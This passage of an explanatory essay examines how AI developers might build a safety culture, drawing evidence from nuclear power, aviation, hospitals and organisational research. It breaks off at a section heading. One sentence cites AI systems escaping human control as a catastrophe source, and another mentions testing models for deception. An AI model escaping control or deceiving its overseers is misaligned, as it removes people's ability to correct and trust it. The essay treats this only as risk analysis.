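# Building a safety culture in AI developers, and what stands in the way

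## What a safety culture is

A safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and habits that determines how much weight an organisation gives safety in its daily work. The idea comes from nuclear power, and other high-hazard industries (those in which one failure can kill many people), such as aviation and rail, have since adopted it. It responds to a common finding that people knew of the hazards before a disaster but their organisations failed to act on them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion after reviewing cases that include Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. These organisations lacked a safety culture, though most had rules and equipment.

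### Origin in the Chernobyl reports

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 during an electrical test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting in Vienna that August, and its panel of senior experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), wrote up the findings within a week as the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report relied on the Soviet account, which attributed the accident mainly to the operators' actions. According to this account, station staff treated the test as an electrical matter with no bearing on the reactor and went ahead without formal approval from the station's own safety group. Operators then withdrew almost all the control rods, which slow the chain reaction, and switched off protective systems. INSAG concluded that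 good procedures were not enough and that plants must supplement them with a "nuclear safety culture", a phrase it did not define.

A second report, in 1988, referred to personal dedication and a questioning attitude. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call by its series number, INSAG-4, defined the term.

The following year, INSAG revised its view of the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). It accepted that several acts it had listed as violations had broken no rule, though it still thought the operators' critical decisions were badly judged. It also gave far more weight to the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods could briefly raise reactivity in the lower part of the core, a fault that staff at another Soviet plant had noticed in 1983 but nobody had corrected. INSAG now found a deficient safety culture among the designers, builders and regulators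 as well as at the plant. Within six years, the term had widened from a comment on operators' conduct to cover everyone whose decisions affect the hazard.

### The 1991 definition, part by part

The IAEA's 1991 report defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives questions of nuclear plant safety, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG, the IAEA advisory group that wrote the report, chose each phrase deliberately.

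*Characteristics and attitudes.* A safety culture includes an organisation's structure as well as its people's attitudes. It requires clear lines of responsibility, adequate staffing and training, and pay that does not reward output at the expense of safety.

In a safety culture, management supplies a framework and staff at every level respond to it. INSAG wanted individuals to respond with a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before a task, a worker asks what could go wrong and what to do if it does. During the task, the worker follows the procedure, avoids shortcuts, and stops to think when something unexpected happens. Afterwards, the worker reports the result, including any mistakes. Managers treat errors mainly as experience to learn from and discipline staff only for gross negligence or repeated failings, which is similar to what safety specialists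 now call a just culture.

Safety is an overriding priority, so it comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. INSAG suggested looking at how managers talk to staff when a plant's restart is delayed for safety reasons, since the delay costs money and everyone can see who accepts the cost.

"The attention warranted by their significance" means that staff should give hazards attention in proportion to their seriousness, rather than treat every hazard with the greatest possible caution. To do this, staff must be able to tell which hazards are significant. Nuclear engineers in 1991 had a fairly settled answer, because they agreed on what the worst accident looked like. The definition doesn't help an industry without such agreement decide which hazards are significant.

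The 1991 wording describes an ideal, so an organisation that does not give safety its due attention has no safety culture. In everyday use the term is more neutral, and every organisation has a safety culture, strong or weak. Other definitions are looser still. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guidance page for British railways, collects several, including the Confederation of British Industry's "the way we do things around here", and concedes that no universal definition exists. The IAEA has widened its 1991 definition. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry on radiation protection, gives a 2016 wording that no longer mentions nuclear plants. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a version that covers behaviours as well as attitudes, and institutions as well as organisations.

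Seven years after the definition of safety culture appeared, the IAEA (1998) noted that it was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it. INSAG had foreseen part of this difficulty. It expected every organisation that read its description to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long set of questions for self-examination.

### Climate, compliance, policies and teams

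An organisation can have good survey results, a clean compliance record, a published policy and a safety department, and still have a poor safety culture. All of these are useful, and an organisation that says it already has a safety culture will usually point to one or more of them.

Safety climate is what employees say in surveys, at a given time, about how seriously their organisation takes safety. It is much easier to measure than culture, and measuring it can reveal a problem early. But a survey records only what employees notice and are willing to report. If everyone in a department has stopped seeing a practice as risky, no one will report it.

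INSAG required staff to comply with rules, and one of its assessment questions is whether they follow procedures "even when quicker methods are available". But it also held that good practices were "not sufficient if applied mechanically". Before the Chernobyl accident, staff disabled the emergency core cooling system, which floods an overheating reactor with water, for a test. The IAEA review of 1992 found that normal procedures did not forbid this and that the chief engineer had approved it. Nobody seems to have asked whether those procedures were good enough. INSAG did not think disabling the system had affected the accident, but still took the episode as a sign of a poor safety culture, because staff had left the system off for much longer than the test needed and had kept the reactor running at half power in the meantime.

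A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The nuclear industry's counterpart is the safety policy statement, which INSAG treated as the primary indication of commitment at the top of a company. Staff and the public can learn from either document what management has promised, but not whether engineers facing a deadline will act on it.

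INSAG wanted large organisations to have independent internal units that scrutinise safety and report to senior management, but a safety team can do little without access or influence. In the interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer complained that other engineers might withhold details from a safety team because they thought it was not "technical enough". A consultant said that some organisations carried out hazard analyses mainly to placate newer staff. Two people's remarks can't establish how common the problem is, but they show how a company can have a safety team and a hazard analysis procedure while its engineers regard safety as somebody else's job.

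### Schein's three levels

The American organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided an organisation's culture into three levels. The surface level consists of visible practices, which he called artifacts: what people do, the forms they fill in, and the layout of the workplace. The middle level consists of stated values, found in policies and speeches. The deepest level consists of unspoken assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely put them into words. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously".

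Nobody can observe an assumption directly, so Schein advised looking for places where practice conflicts with stated values, and then asking what drives the practice. The practitioners' website *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes this advice as a method for nuclear plants.

In an invented example, a biology laboratory requires anyone who gets a sample on their hands to wash them for fifteen minutes. (*Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on AI organisations, cites a real rule like this as an example of overly strict biosafety practice.) The policy is clear, all the staff have signed it, and a safety officer keeps a log beside the sink. But staff rinse for one minute and write "15" in the log.

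An auditor will find nothing wrong with the policy and perfect compliance in the log. A survey may also come out well, because management wrote the policy, hired the officer and paid for the sink, and staff can sincerely say that it takes safety seriously. The officer is at her desk and doesn't know about the one-minute rinse. Only someone who watches the sink, or whom the staff trust enough to tell, will discover that people in the laboratory don't follow the policy.

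The gap could have different explanations. In one laboratory, staff might assume that the samples are harmless because no one has fallen ill. This is how the normalisation of deviance begins, in which repeated departures from a rule come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. In a second laboratory, staff may believe, correctly, that one minute is enough, and that the people who write the rules never listen. They judge the risk well, but they have learned to falsify records, and that habit will spread to other work. Both laboratories fall short of INSAG's standard, under which staff should follow procedures and also suggest improvements. More training might help the first laboratory, but the second needs a better rule and a manager who asks the staff about it.

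Managers cannot rewrite or replace an assumption in an afternoon the way they can a policy or a log. Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn engineers in particular against treating culture like an operating system to install.

### How frontier developers build and release models

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, so even the developer has to test a finished model to find out what it will do.

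The work has four stages, which overlap in practice.

- **Training.** Thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights, over weeks or months, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further rounds of training then reward it for useful and acceptable behaviour.
- **Testing.** Staff, and sometimes outside assessors (organisations independent of the developer), measure what the model can do. They look in particular for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyber attacks or deception.
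- **Internal use.** Employees put the model to work inside the company, often on writing software or on AI research, and may do so well before the public sees it.
- **Release.** The company offers the model through an app or a paid connection, or it publishes the weights for anyone to download.

The company's executives and board can normally stop a model at any of these stages until it is released. After release, the company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

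Everyone else is in a weaker position. Engineers may be able to halt a training run that is failing technically, but management decides whether to abandon it. Testers produce evidence, but they depend on someone with authority to act on it. The evidence is also imperfect. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science in which rewording a question can change the result, and they cite the view of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to influence, because they may not know it has begun.

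A safety team has only the power its company gives it. Kroll and colleagues list safety review without a veto among the AI industry's hazards. They distinguish permission to raise a concern from a prior agreement to treat that concern as decisive. Without such an agreement, staff must argue each case from scratch, usually close to a launch date. Some proposals would move the decision outside the company. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would let an international network of government safety institutes pause development when it judges the risk unacceptable.

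The one-minute rinse has a counterpart in AI development. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires tests for every new model, and a team short of time skips them by labeling its new model a minor update of an old one. The framework remains in force, the safety team keeps its staff, and no untested release appears in the records.

### The argument for a safety culture in AI

Researchers were applying the idea to AI by 2022, when *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* called on organisations responsible for AI systems to build a strong safety culture, with the leadership and mechanisms to maintain it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed organisational failure as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape human control. They argued that a careless organisation could cause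 a disaster even without malice or competitive pressure, and they recommended better safety cultures, audits and several layers of defence.

*Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), by David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, is the fullest early statement of the case for a safety culture in AI and of the difficulties in building one. His argument can be summarized in five premises.

1. **Safety measures become box-ticking where people do not care about safety.** Fraudulent companies have passed audits, and car makers have cheated on emissions tests. Where people do care, the same audits and standards help them.
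2. **A safety culture needs agreement on the risks.** People in AI do not agree on which dangers matter.
3. **Routine and exposure to danger keep a safety culture alive.** Checklists and drills remind staff of the hazard, and people pay more attention when a failure could hurt them. Most AI risks are rare or lie in the future, or would fall mainly on other people, and few of them fit on a checklist.
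4. **Established cultures resist change.** Habits that an organisation forms early are difficult to replace later.
5. **AI developers inherited their habits from academia and start-ups.** Academic researchers seldom consider risks from their own work and prefer to publish openly. Start-ups admire speed and tolerate breakage.

Manheim concluded that AI companies need a safety culture and cannot simply copy an airline's. Because they need something other than ordinary routine to sustain it, he suggested deliberate searches for future risks, audits, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He also thought that little would happen without real commitment from industry leaders.

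The first premise matters most because it is the reason to bother with culture at all. It has some support from people who work on safety methods. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts to AI a technique called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts trace how decisions and controls in a system could lead to harm. In one of its scenarios, an analyst has too little time to review a dataset before launch. The technique could help to build a safety culture, but a company will adopt it only if it already values safety enough to pay for it, which is a circular problem for anyone who hopes to create a culture by introducing such tools. The premise is too strong without qualification, though, because a regulator that can refuse a licence and an automatic shutdown that staff cannot override both affect even companies that care nothing for safety.

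The third premise also needs care, because rarity cannot be the whole obstacle. Reactor meltdowns are rare too, yet nuclear plants have daily routines that guard against them. AI developers would need to break a distant disaster down into things they can check this week. Kroll and colleagues, who reject the idea that AI is a special case, think developers can do a good deal of this. They point to exercises in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why.

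On inherited habits, Kolt (2024) similarly describes the industry as having a culture of "unrelenting progress, not caution". He contrasts it with civil engineering, where safety is part of building a bridge. Kolt, a legal scholar, is characterising the industry rather than measuring it, and the companies he and Manheim describe have since grown and changed. The following sections test these premises, starting with the assumption they all depend on, that culture affects whether accidents happen.

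## How culture affects accidents, and how strong the evidence is

Manheim argues that safety measures turn into box-ticking wherever people do not care about safety. If so, the same measure should work in some organisations and fail in others. Researchers have looked for that difference by watching organisations with good safety records, comparing staff surveys with accident records, and following hospitals that adopted the same checklist.

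The premise does not hold for every safety measure. Kroll and colleagues quote a factory-safety text from 1915 that advised designing machines so that a worker must perform the safe act before the job can go on. Such a guard protects careless workers too. Caring is not enough either. Kroll and colleagues also describe a healthcare model that identified high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but they used past spending as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Culture should therefore matter most for measures that depend on people's judgement and honesty, such as testing, reporting and review, and much of a frontier developer's safety work is of this kind.

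### From a weak signal to a prevented accident

The best-known account of how culture affects accidents comes from the British psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Organisations that handle serious hazards put several defences between the hazard and the people it could hurt, and every defence has gaps. Operators open some gaps by making slips. Designers, managers and maintenance planners create others, sometimes years earlier, and Reason called these latent conditions. An accident happens when the gaps line up, which is why the theory is known as the Swiss cheese model. Culture matters in this account because it can weaken every defence at once. A company that skimps on inspections probably also skimps on training and repairs.

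To close a gap before it causes an accident, people have to notice a small sign of trouble, report it, believe the report and act on it. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, retell a case from the American aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in *Managing the Unexpected*. A seaman lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. He reported the loss, although it was his own fault. His officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land and had the crew search the deck. The next day they commended him at a ceremony. Had they punished him instead, the next seaman to lose a tool might have kept quiet.

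Reason said that an organisation in which this chain holds has an informed culture, meaning that the people who run the system know the current state of everything that makes it safe or unsafe. He thought such a culture had four parts: staff report errors and near misses; they trust that they won't be punished for honest reports (a just culture); in a crisis, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank; and the organisation draws the right conclusions from its information and makes changes, even large ones.

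A problem that staff notice can go unfixed because they don't report it, because managers explain the report away, or because nobody acts on it. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, staff usually fail to report problems because the reporting system is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that what they report will count against them. Kroll and colleagues give Silicon Valley Bank as an example of managers explaining a warning away. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run on its deposits. At Chernobyl, nobody acted on the known fault in the control rods.

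The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that defences tend to decay over time when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs, and that this decay is predictable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* applies his work to AI. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model of layered defences because, in their view, it assumes that failures are random. In practice, one budget cut or rushed schedule can weaken several defences at once, so an organisation that multiplies together the odds of each layer failing will underestimate its risk.

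### Organisations with unusually good records

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They spent long periods with American air traffic controllers, the crews of aircraft carriers and the staff of a Californian electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. The researchers called such organisations high-reliability organisations.

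Roberts (1990), in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, described how aircraft carriers cope with a crowded deck, an inexperienced crew and constant turnover by training continuously and having several people watch the same operation. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flying if they see a danger. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, found that orders came down the ranks in quiet periods, but decisions passed to the people most skilled at the task when traffic grew heavy. In a rehearsed emergency, everyone switched to assigned roles.

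Weick and Sutcliffe later condensed such findings into five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to front-line operations, commitment to recovering from errors, and deference to expertise. A team preoccupied with failure treats an odd reading as information about the state of the system rather than dismissing it as noise. Drawing on the same literature, Kroll and colleagues add that these organisations respect maintenance work, which AI companies tend to value less than novelty.

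This research explains how warning signals can lead to action in a real workplace under pressure. It is weaker evidence that culture causes good safety records, because the Berkeley group chose organisations that were already safe and did not study matching organisations that had failed. If an accident-prone navy had the same five habits, these studies would not have revealed it. A carrier crew also has a large public budget and no competitor that might launch a product first.

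### Safety climate and injuries

Many researchers have compared the results of safety climate surveys with injuries. A meta-analysis pools such studies into one estimate, usually a correlation, which is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together. A negative correlation here means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common.

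Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between the climate of whole groups and safety outcomes, across six studies. This accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation, which is respectable for research on behaviour. But most of the studies in their wider collection, which ranged from sawmills to hair salons, measured everything at a single time, and many relied on workers' own reports of their working conditions and of what had happened to them. A worker who has just been hurt is likely to rate the employer poorly on safety, in which case the injury would explain the survey answer rather than a poor climate explaining the injury.

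*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the studies by whether they measured safety climate before or after the injuries. Group climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, based on 11 results. Past injuries predicted group climate with a correlation of −0.29, based on 10 results. Influence probably runs both ways, and the difference between the two figures is very small. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) found that the link from climate to later injuries was the stronger of the two.

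Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation, which averaged −0.24, could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a good safety climate may not predict injuries at all. Climate predicted injuries less well over longer follow-up periods. The most consistent evidence was for one part of climate, staff's belief that management was committed to safety. Fewer injuries followed where this belief was stronger (−0.30), and the estimated range for that correlation excluded zero.

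Unreported injuries could push the result in the other direction. Beus and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If staff in companies with a poor safety climate hide more of their injuries, those companies will look safer than they are, and the measured link between climate and injuries will be weaker than the real one.

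Some studies measure the steps between culture and accidents. Neal and Griffin (2006) tracked hospital staff over five years. Group climate predicted how motivated people were to work safely, motivation predicted how safely they behaved, and behaviour predicted accidents the following year. Climate did not predict accidents directly, which could be because it works through several steps or because its effect is weak.

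The best evidence that a change in safety climate reduces injuries comes from a small number of experiments. Dov Zohar (2002), in *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety*, arranged for supervisors of maintenance workers to receive weekly feedback on how often they talked to their teams about safety. The supervisors began to do so more often, their teams' climate scores rose and minor injuries fell, while supervisors in the comparison groups carried on as before. The experiment was small and covered minor injuries. More recent researchers have mostly gone back to single surveys. Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, interviewed 321 production workers once at four sites in Tanzania, and Min, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, used a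 similar design for Korean workers.

Injury rates are an unreliable guide to the risk of disaster, because precautions that prevent everyday injuries, such as wearing gloves and holding the handrail, don't prevent explosions. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, falling rates of personal injury had reassured managers.

### Culture surveys and plant records in nuclear power

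A study of American nuclear plants addresses the question more directly, because it compares culture with the safety of the plant itself. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a survey that 2,876 workers completed in the summer of 2010 at 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the country. Its 110 questions covered matters such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training. After collecting the answers, the researchers dropped 50 questions and analysed the other 60. They averaged each site's answers and compared the averages with the site's performance in 2010 and 2011. Morrow and Barnes worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body.

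These are the correlations between a site's overall culture score and some of the performance measures. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Complaints to the regulator about safety | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that pointed to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
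| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Industrial accidents among staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better scores generally had fewer problems. Of the 11 measures in the full study, six had a statistically significant link with the overall score in 2010 and seven in 2011. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, which corresponds to 7 to 21 per cent of the variation. Industrial accidents, the measure most earlier research relied on, had no significant link with the score in either year.

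Some questions were much more informative than others. In both years, the regulator received fewer complaints about sites whose staff reported a strong questioning attitude, the trait INSAG had asked for in 1991. Statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" were nearly useless because almost everybody agreed strongly, whatever the state of the plant. A developer that asks its engineers whether they personally care about safety should expect almost all of them to say yes, whatever the state of its safety practices.

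Morrow and colleagues say that one survey and a set of correlations cannot establish a cause. A capable, well-funded management team could produce both favourable survey answers and well-maintained pumps. The survey ran from June to August, so the 2010 record includes months before it, and staff at a plant that had already had several shutdowns may have rated it lower because of them. The 2011 figures are less affected by this problem because they come after the survey, but some of the correlations had disappeared by then. Inspectors also used judgement when they traced a finding to a wider weakness, and some of their categories resemble survey questions, so those correlations partly compare one opinion of the culture with another. The number of emergency shutdowns depends less on judgement.

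Even so, it is better evidence than the nuclear industry had before. An NRC review of earlier research had found that evidence that culture and management affect safety was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear plants. Nobody could yet gather the same kind of evidence on frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and they keep no common set of performance records.

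### Surgical checklists

Hospitals offer a harder test of Manheim's premise, because many of them have introduced almost the same safety measure under different conditions.

Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, New Delhi, Manila and London. Teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The items included confirming the patient's identity and having team members introduce themselves by name. The researchers compared 3,733 operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

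*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) describes a Michigan project to reduce infections from tubes placed in large veins, using data from 103 intensive-care units. Doctors were to follow five steps, including washing their hands and removing tubes that patients no longer needed. Within three months, the rate in the typical (median) unit fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of tube use to zero. The average rate, which a few units with high rates had pulled up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

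Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use a surgical checklist and made them publish how often they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The result is consistent with a modest benefit, of up to a fifth off the odds of death, but it rules out anything like the near-halving in the eight-hospital study.

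A cultural explanation of the Ontario result is that hospitals adopted the checklist but their teams did not make a habit of using it. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought that many teams had probably not really used the list, although hospitals reported near-complete compliance. *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (Mayer and colleagues, 2016) makes this plausible. It found that teams at five hospitals in England used the checklist in 97 per cent of operations but completed all of it in only 62 per cent. Complications followed 11.2 per cent of the operations with a completed list and 16.9 per cent of the others. The Michigan project involved much more than a checklist. Nurses had authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, units received regular reports of their own infection rates, and a separate programme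 worked on each unit's safety culture.

Another explanation is that the early studies exaggerated the checklist's effect. Neither the eight-hospital study nor the Michigan project had a comparison group, so their results would have included any improvement that was happening anyway. When England copied the Michigan project, *Matching Michigan* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) found that infections fell sharply, but in much the same way in units that had not yet started. People who know that researchers are counting their mistakes may also take more care. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for a new routine to settle. A trial that addressed several of these problems favoured the checklist. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it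 to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The fall in deaths across both hospitals was not statistically significant.

So a checklist can help, but ordering hospitals to use one does not guarantee that it will. It is less certain that culture makes the difference, because few studies measured it. *Changes in Safety Attitude* (Haynes and colleagues, 2011), by the eight-hospital team, reported that the hospitals whose staff improved most in their attitudes to safety also had the largest falls in complications, with a correlation of about 0.7. With only eight hospitals, one or two unusual cases could produce that figure, and staff may also grow keener on safety because they see their patients doing better. The English comparison has a similar weakness, because a form is more likely to be completed when the team is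 well run or the operation goes smoothly. The hospital evidence is consistent with Manheim's premise but does not prove it. It gives regulators and managers a clearer reason not to accept a completed form as proof of safety.

### Perrow, Sagan and accidents that good habits may not prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Systems of this kind are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that there is no time to stop and think. A university has only the first property, since its problems can wait, and a dam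 has only the second, since its workings are simple. Nuclear plants have both, and Perrow thought society should abandon them.

Perrow argued that a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs strict, centrally planned obedience because there is no time for discussion. He thought no organisation could provide both. The Berkeley researchers replied that they had seen authority shift on aircraft carriers and in control rooms, where the same people obeyed orders at quieter times and overruled them at busy ones.

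Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted in 1979, was Perrow's main example. The NRC's own inquiry, as quoted by Morrow and colleagues, concluded instead that the chief deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems". Both readings fit the facts. To decide between them, we would need to know whether a better-run plant of the same design would have avoided the accident, which a single accident cannot show.

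Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tried to find better evidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley view, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. He still found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer drove out and stopped them.

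The danger in this story came from a safety device. Sagan argued that extra safeguards add parts to a system, hide faults and lead people to take greater risks. Kroll and colleagues accept this point when they recommend overlapping responsibilities. He also found that learning was poor, because officers protecting their careers and reputations played down incidents or kept them secret. Strong loyalty inside a unit made this worse, so a tight-knit, disciplined culture can keep incidents from being reported.

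La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that accidents were impossible, and Sagan acknowledged that no American weapon had ever detonated by accident. Supporters of high reliability theory can count each close call as evidence that the last barrier worked, while Perrow's supporters can count it as luck. Both theories are hard to refute, because high reliability supporters can respond to an accident by saying that the organisation was not highly reliable, and Perrow's supporters can respond to years without one by saying that it has not happened yet.

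On either view, an organisation can reduce the risk by changing the system as well as the people, and this is where Perrow's argument is most useful to AI developers. A company can pause a training run for a week, which gives it slack that the operators of an overheating reactor do not have, but it loses that slack once it publishes the model's weights. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* takes up the engineer Nancy Leveson's related principle that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. A predictive policing model may pass every technical test for bias and still send more officers to neighbourhoods that police already over-patrol, because officers' habits shape both how they use the model and the data it later learns from. Engineers with good habits would still miss this problem unless somebody had the job of looking beyond the model to how police use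 it.

### Is culture a label for accidents that have already happened?

Investigators have blamed culture for many disasters. Morrow and colleagues list five from a single decade, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Sceptics reply that blaming culture explains nothing, because if investigators infer a bad culture from an accident, they cannot then use it to explain that accident. Any large organisation has unfinished repairs and memos that people ignored, but nobody goes through the files of companies where nothing went wrong. Psychologists call the wider problem hindsight bias, meaning that warnings look obvious once people know the outcome.

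Chernobyl, the first accident blamed on poor safety culture, supports the sceptics. INSAG made that diagnosis in 1986 and repeated it in 1992, even though it had by then revised much of its account of the accident. The diagnosis may therefore not depend much on the facts.

The inquiry into a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 suggests how to use the word "culture" more carefully. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian while the test driver was looking at her phone. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, American transport investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its test drivers poorly and done too little about the fact that people tend to stop paying attention when a machine is in charge. They described all three failings as consequences of an inadequate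 safety culture. The failings explain most of what happened, and another company could check itself for each of them. Attributing them to culture adds the claim that they had a common source. That claim could be wrong, but investigators could test it by looking for similar neglect in parts of the company that had nothing to do with the crash.

The best way to answer the sceptics is to measure culture before the outcome is known. Beus and colleagues did this by isolating studies that surveyed workers first and counted injuries afterwards, and Morrow and colleagues did it with the 2011 plant records. Both found modest links. Culture is therefore more than a label applied after accidents, but it predicts much less than a reader of accident reports would suppose, because those reports cover only organisations where something went wrong.

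### Why a company cannot simply install a culture

Even if culture does reduce accidents, a company may not be able to improve its culture simply by deciding to. Kroll and colleagues object to treating culture as one more component with a predictable effect on risk. In their account, culture determines which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but it does not itself prevent accidents. Whether the override succeeds depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards.

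Experiments on group decisions often assign one member to play devil's advocate, but this has limited effect when the others can tell that the dissent is a formality. An official critic who cannot see the relevant information, or whom managers can punish, provides only the appearance of scrutiny. Documentation can also become a formality, and a large volume of irrelevant records may be worse than none. Before the Challenger launch, several engineers gave warnings openly but were overruled.

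There is also less research on what produces a good safety climate than on what a good climate predicts. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) describes the causes as "not well established". A literature review prepared for the NRC by PNNL, an American national laboratory, called for more attention to how organisations create and keep a safety culture. The meta-analyses show that commitment at the top matters, but not how managers can persuade staff who have stopped believing in that commitment.

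Kroll and colleagues say that training teams together can substantially improve safety when it helps people speak across ranks and share an understanding of what the system is doing. Their most developed example of how to improve safety comes from large internet companies, which employ site reliability engineers to keep services running. Managers and engineers agree beforehand how much failure a service may have in a given period, an allowance they call an error budget. Once a service has used up its budget, the engineers can delay the launch of new features without having to argue for each delay. Executives can usually overrule them, but the company must then write up what happened and why.

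This change in culture began with a rule. The rule worked because leaders had committed themselves before they came under pressure. It also helped that outages cost these companies money, so reliability was in their long-term interest. Kroll and colleagues think that when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, the commitment has to come from outside, through regulation or similar pressure.

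## How nuclear power and aviation built safety cultures

American nuclear operators and airlines both changed how they handled safety after accidents in the 1970s. In both industries, a crew at another company had already survived the same mistake, but the people who later had the accident never heard about it. Pilots and reactor operators also face the routine and danger that Manheim thinks sustain a safety culture, so their history is a good test of his premise.

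### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

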